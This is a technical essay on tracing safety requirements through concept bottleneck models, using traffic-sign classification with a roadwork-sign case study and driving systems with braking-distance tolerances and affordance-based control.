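In practice, $m$ will often be negative because the worst case includes impossible signs, such as a sign with several shapes. Group constraints also help here. Where exactly one concept in a group can be present, the worst case includes only the least favourable one, which excludes signs with several shapes.

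A small neural network is more flexible but has no such formula. Koh and colleagues used one with three layers to grade the x-rays. To verify a head like this, engineers can use a solver, a program that searches for concept values that satisfy the network's equations but violate the requirement. If the solver proves that there are none, the requirement holds. This is much easier with ten concepts than with thousands of pixels. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) poses the verification problem for whole traffic-sign classifiers, with robustness as its main example of a property to prove. Concepts also make it easy to write more useful requirements, such as one that applies "whenever the sign shows a bicycle", which nobody can write as a condition on pixels.

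The easiest head to verify may have other weaknesses. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head with a linear one, accuracy on the x-rays stayed about the same, but correcting wrong concept values improved the answers less, for reasons they could not explain.

### Concept embeddings and side channels

All these checks assume that the concepts contain enough information for the task. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) deliberately tested a case where the concepts contained too little, with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes of celebrity photographs. Six hard concepts have only 64 combinations, so a head that received only these values could output at most 64 of the classes.

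Their solution was to represent each concept by a vector, called an embedding, instead of a single value. For concept $i$, the network computes one vector for "present", $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+}$, and one for "absent", $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{-}$. From these it estimates the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and then passes $f$ a mixture:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{-}.$$

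A person can correct a concept by setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. To make such corrections work well, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replaced some probabilities with the true labels during training.

Traceability is harder because the network computes both vectors from the image. Two photographs with the same concept probabilities can give $f$ different vectors and so get different answers. In the junction example, the reviewer's sixteen rows would no longer describe the inputs to $f$. The row for an approaching ambulance would cover a region of vectors, and the engineers would have to show that $f$ outputs "stop" throughout that region.

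A side channel goes further by giving $f$ a separate set of unnamed values $\psi(x)$, also computed from the image, so the output becomes $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$. In a strict bottleneck, two images with the same concept values always get the same answer, so checking $f$ covers every image. With a side channel, the same values for the four junction concepts could lead to "stop" on one image and "continue" on another. The output can then depend on more than the named concepts, and a link from the ambulance requirement to the ambulance concept describes only one of the influences on the decision. Koh and colleagues add that editing one concept no longer isolates its effect, since the side channel may contain information about the same concept.

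Some researchers nevertheless add unnamed values to keep unrelated information out of the named ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a proposal based on the idea that concepts pick up unrelated information because the bottleneck is too narrow. The extra values would hold that information instead. Even if this works and the named concepts become clearer, the trace can no longer show that the output depends only on them.

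*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) describes a concept predictor that also guesses the answer directly. The system switches to this side channel when the predictor is uncertain about the concepts. Engineers could at least log which answers came through the concepts. But the system would bypass the concepts in the uncertain cases, where a reviewer would most want the requirements to apply. A safety engineer would probably prefer the system to switch to a cautious action instead.

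*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that requiring a strict bottleneck is often a mistake, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a network restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. The paper proposes letting networks use information outside the list, provided that it stays separate from the part of each concept that a person can correct. To encourage this separation, it adds a training loss that measures the error in the final answer when the true concept values replace the predicted ones.

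He tested the idea on the birds with only 22 concepts, comparing an independently trained bottleneck with a network that had 500 unnamed values beside the concepts. The second network's accuracy was 73.3%, against 47.6% for the bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts almost equally well. Both had linear heads, so he could compare their weights. For each species, the two heads shared on average 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the figure for the network with unnamed values was 2.01.

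This is good evidence that the network used the named concepts in much the same way as the strict bottleneck did. But its answers still cannot be traced through the named concepts alone, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. After several concept corrections, the network was more accurate than the strict bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unnamed values were clearly affecting the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts, and that this is a legitimate safety concern, but he treats it as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it. His argument is convincing for a bird guide, but in a safety-critical system, a large gain in accuracy from unnamed values is a reason to look for the missing concepts.

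If the engineers cannot find them, they could still keep part of the claim by limiting how much the side channel can change each class score. If it can raise or lower each score by at most $B$, a requirement still holds when the named concepts alone give the right class a lead of more than $2B$. For a linear head, a reviewer could check this with the formula above, requiring $m > 2B$ instead of $m > 0$.

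### Finding concepts in a network already trained

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes a way to find concepts inside an existing network and use them in a safety argument. This suits engineers who already have a working network and don't want to replace it.

Their method rests on an earlier finding that networks often represent concepts as directions. For each image, a layer produces a vector of numbers $a$. A concept has a direction $w$ in this layer if $w \cdot a$ is above some threshold for images that contain the concept and below it for images that do not. Schwalbe and Schels call $w$ a "concept embedding", but unlike the embeddings described above, $w$ is the same for every image. Engineers find it by training a simple linear classifier on the layer's outputs.

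The classifier's accuracy indicates how well the layer represents the concept, and $w \cdot a$ indicates how strongly the network detects it in a particular image. Engineers can also calculate how the final output changes when $a$ moves slightly along the direction $w$. If the score for "50 km/h" rises as $a$ moves in the "digit 5" direction, the digit counts in favour of that answer.

Schwalbe and Schels propose two uses for these directions. The first is to enforce rules. Engineers choose relevant concepts, for example from the vocabulary of a program that generates synthetic road scenes, and use them to write formal rules. Some rules are plausibility checks, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". Others are safety requirements, such as detecting pedestrians equally well whatever colour they wear. A solver then checks whether the network follows the rules. Some solvers calculate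 upper and lower bounds on the outputs, while others handle general linear constraints. If the network breaks a rule, the engineers retrain it with counterexamples and a modified loss.

The other use is to split the network. Engineers identify the concepts it has learned, remove weak connections, and cut the network where the concepts appear. One part then computes the concepts and the other computes the output from them, much like $g$ and $f$. They test the parts, retrain them where necessary, and assess each one separately. Schwalbe and Schels expect this to help because they think the effort of making a safety argument grows exponentially with the network's size.

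Schwalbe and Schels also drew up a template that shows where the concepts belong in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its top goal is that the system is safe to operate, and one goal beneath it is that the network is unlikely to contain systematic faults. Engineers support this with evidence that the network performs safely on representative tests, withstands relevant disturbances of the input, and uses correct concepts and relations. To show the last of these, they check that the network represents the essential concepts, such as digits for speed limits, and reasons sensibly from them. They can assess the reasoning by extracting rules from the network and judging them, or by verifying rules they wrote themselves. Schwalbe and Schels found few quantitative methods for showing that a network uses the right concepts, and meant their measurements to fill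 this gap.

Their experiment tested only whether they could find the directions. They trained a classifier on 15 classes of German traffic signs, with 98.2% accuracy, and searched one of its layers for directions corresponding to the digits on speed-limit signs. An earlier method examined one position in the layer at a time, which proved too narrow because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. They therefore used a window of 3 by 4 positions, large enough to cover a whole digit.

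To score a direction, they compared the area where it detected the digit with the area where the digit really was. The score is the area that the two have in common divided by the total area that they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. They tried several training losses, each with and without first training the direction to tell windows with the digit from windows without it. For the digit 3, the average scores over ten runs included these:

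| Loss used to find the direction | Overlap with pretraining | Overlap without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Weighted intersection, smoothed targets | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| Overlap score itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The best score, 0.473, is moderate. If the detected and true areas were equal in size, about 64% of each would overlap the other. Schwalbe and Schels used the same traffic-sign classifier in every case, yet scores ranged from 0.011 to 0.473 across all the losses they tried. This spread matters more for traceability than the best score does, because a low score may mean only that the search was poor, and an assessor could not conclude from it that the network lacks the concept. They did not test enforcing rules or splitting the network, and planned to apply the methods to pedestrian detection next.

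One reason to be careful with such directions is that they tend to be less accurate than concepts that engineers train a network to predict. When Koh and colleagues searched an ordinary bird classifier for the 112 attributes, the average error was 9%, compared with 3% in a concept bottleneck. On the x-rays, the correlation between predicted and true findings was 0.72 in the ordinary network and 0.84 in the bottleneck.

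An accurate direction may also play no part in the decision, because a layer can contain information that later layers do not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, warns that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Measuring how the output changes along $w$ partly addresses this, but moving along $w$ may also change other concepts. Cutting the network at the concepts would settle whether the decision depends on them, provided that the second part receives nothing else. The result would be a concept bottleneck, but its concepts would be less accurate than if the engineers had trained it as one from the start.

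A direction can also detect a correlated concept instead of the one it is named after, as with "octagonal" and "stop". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives an upper bound on the error a predictor can achieve without direct evidence of a concept. Suppose that $s$ other concepts each have a value that reveals the missing concept with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and that each takes this value with probability at least $\beta$. A predictor that sees only those other concepts can have an error of at most $\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 5$, this is about 5%. A direction that is right 95% of the time could therefore be detecting only other concepts that usually occur with the named one.

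Good performance on the final task does not guarantee that the concepts are meaningful, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random mixtures. Wang and Paschke cite studies in which even random words could keep accuracy high once there were nearly as many words as numbers in the layer's vector.

One precaution is to check where in the image the evidence for a concept comes from, as the overlap score does. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into the network by tying each concept to a particular part of the image, so a person can see whether the "bone spur" output responds to the bone. The network performed about as well as standard concept bottlenecks on medical images. Another precaution, used in *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), is to search for inputs that break a rule about concepts. Such inputs can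 be used in retraining, as Schwalbe and Schels suggested. If the search finds none, the rule may still be false. Even a formal proof of the rule would be little evidence about real pedestrians or signs if the directions are unreliable.

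## Tracing one requirement through a traffic-sign classifier

Costa de Araujo and colleagues traced one requirement from a vehicle function down to individual concept values. Their example is an assistant that controls a car on the highway and detects construction zones. When its traffic-sign classifier identifies a roadwork sign, the assistant prompts the driver to take over. If the classifier misses the sign, the driver gets no prompt.

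### From the sign to its parts

The high-level requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." Costa de Araujo and colleagues refine it in two steps. The first requires recall and precision, which can be measured for any classifier, to each reach a threshold $\theta$. Recall here is the share of roadwork images that the classifier labels Roadwork, and precision is the share of images labeled Roadwork that are roadwork images. They treat recall as the critical measure because low precision means the car sometimes hands over control unnecessarily.

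With an ordinary network, the engineers would have to stop there. With a concept layer they can go on, because a roadwork sign has a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction symbol. Each of these becomes a requirement of its own:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Roadwork signs shall be detected |
| SR1.1 | Recall of the class Roadwork is at least $\theta$ |
| SR1.2 | Precision of the class Roadwork is at least $\theta$ |
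| SR1.3 | Recall of "main colour white" on roadwork signs is at least $\theta$ |
| SR1.4 | Recall of "border colour red" on roadwork signs is at least $\theta$ |
| SR1.5 | Recall of "triangular" on roadwork signs is at least $\theta$ |
| SR1.6 | Recall of "construction site symbol" on roadwork signs is at least $\theta$ |

They add that engineers can measure concepts that should be absent. A roadwork sign has no digits, so any concept value indicating a digit is an error.

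Some of the four concept requirements divide the task more than others. Engineers can check for a white background, a red border or a triangular shape on many kinds of sign, but the construction symbol appears only on roadwork signs in this benchmark. Its label is therefore "yes" exactly when the class is Roadwork, which makes SR1.6 almost the same requirement as SR1.1. The hardest part of the original task is now in one concept, but it is not much smaller. Testing on these photographs also cannot show whether the output responds to the symbol or to the whole roadwork sign.

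### A budget for the four recalls

Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not say how high the thresholds should be. The arithmetic here is not theirs, but it shows how engineers could derive the concept thresholds from the class threshold. Let $r_1, \dots, r_4$ be the four concept recalls, all measured on roadwork images. Each concept is wrong on a share $1 - r_k$ of these images. In the worst case, no two concepts fail on the same image, so the shares add up:

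$$P(\text{all four right}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{4} (1 - r_k).$$

Four recalls of 0.99 therefore guarantee only that all four concepts are right on at least 96% of roadwork images. If the errors were independent, the figure would be $0.99^4$, or 96.1%. If they all fell on the same images, as might happen with a sign covered in snow, it would be 99%. The engineers usually don't know how the errors overlap, so they have to assume the worst case.

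To guarantee a recall of 0.99, the engineers must keep the sum of the four error shares to at most 0.01. If they divide this total equally, each concept needs a recall of 0.9975. They can also divide it unequally. For example, if colours and shapes are easier to recognise than symbols, the engineers might require 0.999 for the white background, the red border and the triangle, and 0.993 for the construction symbol.

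The recalls have to be measured on roadwork images alone, as the requirements specify. The benchmark's test set contains about 480 roadwork images and 3,500 images of triangular signs, according to counts in *RoadSignsClassification* (tronik27, 2021). A recall of 0.99 for "triangular" across all triangular signs allows 35 misses. If all 35 were on roadwork signs, the recall for those signs would be below 0.93.

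Even with all four concepts right, the decision head $f$ could give the wrong answer, because $g$ might also report something that is not there, such as a bicycle. The engineers can rule this out by running $f$ on every accepted combination that includes the four concepts. Suppose the system accepts at most three digits, at most three symbols, one main colour, one shape and one border colour, in line with the run-time rules that Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose. With the four roadwork concepts present, there are 93 ways to add digits and 301 ways to add other symbols, which makes 27,993 combinations. A computer can check them all almost instantly. If the answer is always Roadwork, the four recalls guarantee the class recall, except for images that the system rejects.

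Such high recalls are hard to demonstrate. Engineers would need to test about 1,200 independent images without a miss to be 95% confident that a recall is at least 0.9975. The benchmark has only 480 roadwork images, and they are far from independent. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012), the paper that describes the benchmark, reports that it contains 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from a car driving past. The 480 images therefore show only about 16 signs. If a classifier recognised all 16, the engineers could be 95% confident only that it would recognise more than about 83% of new signs.

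### Fifty runs on the German benchmark

Costa de Araujo and colleagues tested the approach on this benchmark, using 43 concepts and 43 sign classes. For the concept predictor $g$, they adapted EfficientNet V2, an image network already trained on general photographs. The decision head $f$ was a small neural network with two hidden layers. They trained the two parts sequentially, using hard concepts with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they trained a plain network with the same architecture as $g$ to predict the class directly. They repeated the experiment 50 times from different random starting values.

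| Measure | Concept bottleneck, mean | Plain network, mean | Concept bottleneck, best | Plain network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision, averaged over classes | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall, averaged over classes | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

On the 12,630 test images, the mean accuracies correspond to about 336 wrong labels for the concept bottleneck and 119 for the plain network. The gap in recall is wider than the gap in accuracy. Recall is averaged over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones, and the wider gap suggests that the bottleneck probably lost more accuracy on rare signs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the yes-or-no values and partly to a lack of tuning.

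On roadwork signs, the bottleneck's recall was on average about 2 points lower than the plain network's, which is roughly ten more missed images out of 480. The best bottleneck missed one image, which it labelled Yield. The best plain network had higher recall, so it must have missed none.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues conclude from their best run that fine-tuning could shrink the gap to one misprediction. That is optimistic because they identified the best run by its results on the test images. The runs differed only in their random starting values, so part of its score may be due to luck on those images. Before putting that network into a car, engineers would have to measure its recall again on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

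In another respect, the result is better than it sounds, because the requirement is about signs, while SR1.1 counts photographs. The best bottleneck missed only one photograph, so it recognised at least 29 of the 30 photographs of each roadwork sign in the test set. A system that took a majority vote as the car approached would have recognised every sign. The average run is harder to judge, because its ten extra misses could be scattered over many signs or concentrated on one. Errors on this benchmark tend to cluster. Stallkamp and colleagues found that one overexposed priority sign caused more than 15% of the errors of the best classifier in their competition. Engineers should therefore set a minimum recall for whole signs as well as for photographs.

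The benchmark is also easy by current standards. Stallkamp and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 98.84% for people and 99.46% for the best network of 2011. The top result on the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which runs the benchmark, is 99.71%. The photographs come from about ten hours of driving in Germany, all in daylight, so they provide no evidence about construction zones at night.

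Each photograph is also cropped to one sign with a narrow margin, so the classifier doesn't have to find the sign. In a car, a detector has to find it first, and its misses count against the same budget. If the detector finds 99% of roadwork signs and the classifier recognises 99% of those it receives, the combined recall is just over 98%. Researchers test detection separately, for example on Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, which has 900 road scenes with up to six signs in each. Costa de Araujo and colleagues did not test their classifier together with a detector.

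### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Class accuracy does not reveal wrong concepts, so Costa de Araujo and colleagues sorted the test images into a "concept-label alignment matrix." An image's concepts count as correct only if all 43 values are correct.

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Wrong label** | 0 | 285 |

The zero means $f$ never gave a wrong label when it received the right concepts, so every wrong label traces back to at least one wrong concept. A trace requires this, but the number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each of the 43 classes has one correct row of yes-or-no values, so the 12,288 images test $f$ on at most 43 different inputs. Engineers could establish the same thing by feeding $f$ those rows directly.

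The images provide more information about $g$, which got all 43 concepts right on 97.3% of them. For 57 of the other 342 images, or one in six, the label was correct even though $g$ got at least one concept wrong.

One of the 57 is a sign that ends an 80 km/h speed limit. It is round and white, with the digits 8 and 0, diagonal stripes and no red border. The concept predictor got all of this right except that it also reported a red border, perhaps because the background was dark. The label was still correct. However, a sign that *starts* an 80 km/h limit has the same colour, shape and digits, plus a red border and no stripes, so the predicted values were one concept away from both signs. The sign definitions don't favour either label, so the choice came from whatever $f$ had learned in training.

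Costa de Araujo and colleagues call such cases "particularly worrying". They say a high number would suggest that the explanations are not fully trustworthy, because the number indicates how much the model relies on its concepts. This needs qualifying, because the decision head receives only the concept values, so it must have used them to reach the 57 correct labels.

A harmless explanation is that $f$ tolerates errors in the output of $g$. If $g$ misses the red border of a roadwork sign but finds the construction symbol, the remaining values are still closer to Roadwork than to any other class. A good decision head should still classify the sign correctly, which is better for the driver.

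However, sequential training may also have fitted $f$ to the recurring errors of this particular $g$. If $g$ often predicts a red border on dark signs that end a speed limit, $f$ can learn that a red border together with stripes means the end of a limit. The "red border" output would then indicate something other than a red border. Hard concepts limit this problem more than soft ones, but they do not rule it out.

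Engineers could tell these explanations apart with two quick checks. They could compare each of the 57 sets of values with the 43 correct rows and see whether the label belongs to the closest row. They could also train a second decision head on the true concept labels, so that its training excludes the mistakes of $g$. If the second head gets the same images right, the original probably did not depend on a learned pattern of mistakes.

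In either case, the 57 images meet the class requirement, but any of them that shows a roadwork sign with one of its four concepts missing fails the concept requirements. The recorded explanation is also wrong, which would matter to an investigator using the logs to work out what the car had detected. The correct labels may not last either, since retraining $f$ could easily reverse the result in the 80 km/h case. An assessor should therefore count the traced path as having worked as described on 12,288 images, not on all 12,345 that received the correct label.

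### Following a failure back to a concept

For the missed roadwork sign, the trace works well up to a point. The engineers start from the violated requirement, SR1.1, and compare the predicted concepts with the correct row for Roadwork. White, red border and triangular are all present, and only the construction symbol is missing, so the failure belongs to SR1.6. Without the symbol, the values match the Yield row exactly, so $f$ was right to output Yield. If the engineers change the missing value to "yes" and run $f$ again, it correctly outputs Roadwork. The fault must therefore be in $g$. With the plain network, they would have known only that it had labelled a roadwork sign as Yield.

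Heidemann and colleagues predicted this confusion, but their fix, splitting the triangle concept, would help only partly here. The classifier might then choose another warning sign, such as "bicycles crossing", which would fail to prompt the driver just as "yield" would. The engineers would still have to improve recognition of the construction symbol, or require a hand-over whenever the symbol on a warning sign is unreadable.

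Classifiers that don't use concepts also have difficulty with the symbol. Stallkamp and colleagues found that people and most of the classifiers in their competition mostly confused warning signs with one another, because they recognised the shape but misread the picture inside it. This is a reason to give the symbol a larger share of the error budget, or to spend most of the effort on it.

To compare failures, Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the Hamming distance between an image's predicted concept values and the correct row. They propose it as a measure of severity, since an ordinary error count treats all misclassifications alike. Their examples cover a wide range:

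| True sign | Label given | Concept errors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | Construction symbol missed | 1 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | Red border added | 1 |
| Priority road | No entry | Yellow, white border and square missed | 3 |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | White, red border, triangular and ice missed; blue, round and arrow added | 7 |

Engineers who look at the images with the largest distances first will quickly find poor photographs and unusual conditions. The image with seven errors was badly degraded, and the priority sign was partly hidden and in shadow.

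The distance is a misleading measure of severity because how far the concept values are from the truth has little to do with what the car does next. The missed roadwork sign, the one failure the whole chain of requirements exists to prevent, has a distance of 1, the smallest an error can have. The harmless error about the red border on the 80 km/h sign has the same distance.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) starts from the consequences instead. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and the causes and effects of each. If a sign classifier confuses one category with another, the car may brake or accelerate abruptly, and if it produces no output, the car may ignore an important sign. In this analysis, the severity depends on which sign the classifier confused with which, and on how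 the car uses the output. Engineers could use a list of consequences to decide which failures to repair first, and the concept errors to decide where to look for the cause.

Some of these errors are easier to detect than others without knowing the true sign. For the priority sign, $f$ received no concepts. No sign in the catalogue matches that input, but $f$ must output one of the 43 classes, and it output No entry. A rule that every sign must have a colour and a shape would catch this error. Such a rule would not catch the other two wrong labels, because their concept values describe a complete Yield sign and a complete Keep right sign.

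For the missed roadwork sign, the trace ends at "the concept predictor did not report the construction symbol". The engineers can look at the photograph and guess why, or collect more photographs of the symbol and retrain. But they cannot trace the error inside the concept predictor $g$, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge is still a black box. Retraining could also change its predictions for the other 42 concepts, since a single network predicts them all.

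It is still unclear whether all this makes the car safer. The plain network had better roadwork recall, which is the measure most closely related to the hazard. The concept layer could make up for this if it helped engineers find and repair faults they would otherwise have missed, or if it let the car reject wrong answers while driving. Costa de Araujo and colleagues give examples of how both might work, but they did not repair the fault with the construction symbol and retest the network, and they do not report how many of the 285 wrong labels their rules would have caught.

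## Objects, distances and traffic lights in driving systems

Unlike a system that recognises road signs, a driving system outputs a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes, and has to choose it again many times a second. Many of its concepts are also numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, whereas each concept on a road sign is either present or absent. A requirement on a number has to include the allowed error, so engineers need a way to derive that figure.

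### How wrong a distance may be

Suppose the safety requirement is that a car travelling at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) stops at least 2 m short of a stationary obstacle in its lane. The concept predictor $g$ estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the decision head $f$ commands full braking when the estimate falls to 30 m. The figures are invented, but engineers would do the same calculation with measured ones.

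Let $v$ be the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes take hold, and $a$ the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ m}.$$

If the estimate is too high by $e$ metres, braking starts when the obstacle is really $30 - e$ metres away. The car stops in time if $30 - e - 26.25 \ge 2$, so $g$ may overestimate the distance by at most 1.75 m. The trace then has four levels:

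| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The car stops at least 2 m short of a stationary obstacle in its lane |
| High-level requirement | The software commands full braking before the obstacle is closer than 28.25 m |
| Low-level requirement on $f$ | Command full braking when the estimate is 30 m or less, and hold it until the car has stopped |
| Requirement on the concept | The estimate falls to 30 m or less before the true distance falls below 28.25 m |

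The requirement in the last row is narrower than "accurate to within 1.75 m". A 5 m error when the obstacle is 60 m away does not violate it, and neither does an underestimate, which makes the car brake early. Early braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the engineers would limit underestimates too, but they would trace that limit to a different hazard and might arrive at a different figure.

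The tolerance also depends on things that $g$ has no influence over:

| Change to the assumptions | Stopping distance | Allowed overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25 m | 1.75 m |
| Brakes take hold after 0.6 s | 27.75 m | 0.25 m |
| True speed is 15.5 m/s | 27.77 m | 0.23 m |
| Car slows at 5.5 m/s² | 27.95 m | 0.05 m |
| Car slows at 5 m/s² | 30.00 m | None |

In the last case, which a wet road could cause, the car would touch the obstacle just as it stopped, even if the estimate were perfect. The requirement on the concept therefore needs links to the requirements on the brakes, the speed sensor and the computer's response time. If a supplier changes the brakes, the engineers can follow the link and recalculate the 1.75 m.

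The 0.5 s has to include the wait for the next image. At ten images a second, the car travels 1.5 m between images, so omitting that wait would leave only 0.25 m of the tolerance. The engineers also have to define where the distance starts. A camera behind the windscreen can sit more than a metre behind the front bumper, so labels measured from the camera could use up most of the tolerance on their own.

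The engineers could raise the trigger from 30 m to 35 m, which would increase the tolerance to 6.75 m. But the car would then react to objects farther away, whose distance is usually harder to estimate from an image.

### Driving from a few measured quantities

Networks of this kind are older than the term "concept bottleneck". *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) trained one on 12 hours of human driving in a racing game. From a single image, the network estimates 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written controller then computes steering and speed from these numbers and the car's current speed. In the terms used here, the network is $g$ and the controller is $f$.

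The estimated distance to the car ahead in the same lane was off by 4.74 m on average, compared with the 1.75 m tolerance derived above. An average is also unsuitable for checking this requirement, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors or how large the worst ones were. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 38% of the estimates would be more than 1.75 m too high. Reducing that share to one in a thousand would require an average error of about 0.45 m. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the network's average covers cars up to 50 m away. Chen and colleagues found the estimates reliable up to 30 m and noisier beyond that, where a car is only a tiny spot in a 280 by 210 pixel image.

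Yet the system drove in the game without a collision. Chen and colleagues explain that the controller constantly corrects the car's position, so scattered errors do little harm. The other cars were also usually moving, so the car approached them at less than its own speed. At the top speed of 72 km/h, a car with the reaction time and brakes assumed above would need 43 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, which is beyond the reliable range. The lack of collisions in the game is therefore weak evidence that the system would stop in time for a broken-down car.

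The controller has no single trigger like the 30 m above. When it follows another car at distance $\ell$, it sets a target speed of

$$v = v_{\max}\left(1 - \exp\left(-\tfrac{c}{v_{\max}}\,\ell - d\right)\right),$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants that engineers calibrate. A small error in $\ell$ changes the target speed by $c\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{c}{v_{\max}}\,\ell - d\right)$ times the error. This factor is largest at short range, so the requirement on the concept would be a curve, with the tightest tolerance for the nearest cars.

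A reviewer can also see from the list that none of the 13 numbers describes a car behind in the next lane, because the camera faces forwards. Chen and colleagues compensated by assuming that their car is faster than the other traffic and making it wait for a set time after overtaking before it moves over. The reviewer can find this assumption by reading the controller, and can see that it would be unacceptable on a real motorway.

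Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, extended the approach to city streets in CARLA, a driving simulator. They use six "affordances", which are attributes of the surroundings that limit what the car may do:

| Concept | Possible values | Effect in the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard directly ahead | Yes or no | Full braking if the probability exceeds 0.7 |
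| Red light | Yes or no | Gradual braking if the probability exceeds 0.9 |
| Speed sign | None, 30, 60 or 90 km/h | Sets the target speed |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0 to 50 m | Sets the following speed |
| Angle to the road | −π to π | Steering |
| Distance to the centreline | −2 to 2 m | Steering |

Sauer and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 0.9 for red lights reduced false alarms while the car still stopped reliably. They chose a lower threshold for hazards because preventing a crash matters more.

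The hazard concept is a yes-or-no value, labelled "yes" when a car or pedestrian is in a zone that reaches 8.2 m ahead of the front axle. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, a car can stop within 8.2 m only at speeds up to about 26 km/h. The zone is long enough at 20 km/h, the limit Sauer and colleagues set for their comparison with other systems, but at 60 km/h the same car would need more than 31 m. The controller could use the distance concept to slow down earlier for a vehicle ahead, but the list has no distance concept for pedestrians. An engineer who traced the pedestrian requirement to "hazard directly ahead" would have to limit the requirement to low speeds or add a concept.

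Two other definitions need the same care. At a junction, "distance to the centreline" refers to the lane the navigation command selects, so the correct value for the same image depends on that command. "Distance to the vehicle ahead" is set to 50 m when there is no vehicle, so if $g$ misses a car 28 m away, the miss may appear as an overestimate of up to 22 m. One such miss in a hundred images adds at most 0.22 m to the average error, so engineers should report misses separately and give them their own requirement.

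In a new town with new weather and other traffic, the system reached its destination in 64% of the trials, compared with 44% for the best of three alternatives. It did worse than one of them when driving straight in the new town. Sauer and colleagues traced the problem to a single concept, the estimated distance to the centreline. In one weather condition, tree shadows on the road disturbed this estimate, and the car sometimes drifted off the street. The steering formula worked as written, so they knew to repair the half of the system that estimates the concepts.

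A learned policy can replace the hand-written controller. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) trains one by trial and error on affordances such as route points and the distance to the nearest stop sign. In its first variant, the simulator supplies the true values, so engineers can study $f$ before building $g$. However, the paper's stated long-term goal is to eliminate hand-designed affordances, and much later work also moved away from them.

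### Outputs that the decision uses, and outputs it only displays

Many driving networks produce readable outputs, such as boxes around cars or the colour of a traffic light. An engineer can check whether a requirement can be traced through these outputs by listing every input to the part that chooses the manoeuvre. In conditional affordance learning, the inputs are the six affordances, the car's speed and the navigation command. If a system's list also includes hidden features, meaning internal values without names, they act as a side channel. The engineer can also delete the readable outputs and run the system again. If the car drives exactly as before, the system was displaying those outputs but not using them to drive.

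Training a network on labelled reasons does not ensure that it uses them to choose an action. BDD-OIA, a dataset from 2020, labels driving scenes with suitable actions and the objects that explain them, such as a red light as a reason to stop. As in the bone-spur example, a network with separate branches for the action and the reason only displays the reason, whereas a concept bottleneck derives the action from it. Both networks could score equally well on the dataset.

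The Neural Motion Planner of 2019 is a mixed case because its decision depends on a readable map, but the map does not show which objects the network found. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the planner's object detection and motion prediction as auxiliary tasks, which are extra training targets beside the driving task. The decision comes from a cost map. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) explains that, with such maps, the network assigns a cost to each location at each future moment, and the planner ranks possible paths by their cost. A high cost could come from a pedestrian, a kerb or a red light, so engineers could attach the rule "never choose a path through a high-cost area" to the map but not "stop at red lights".

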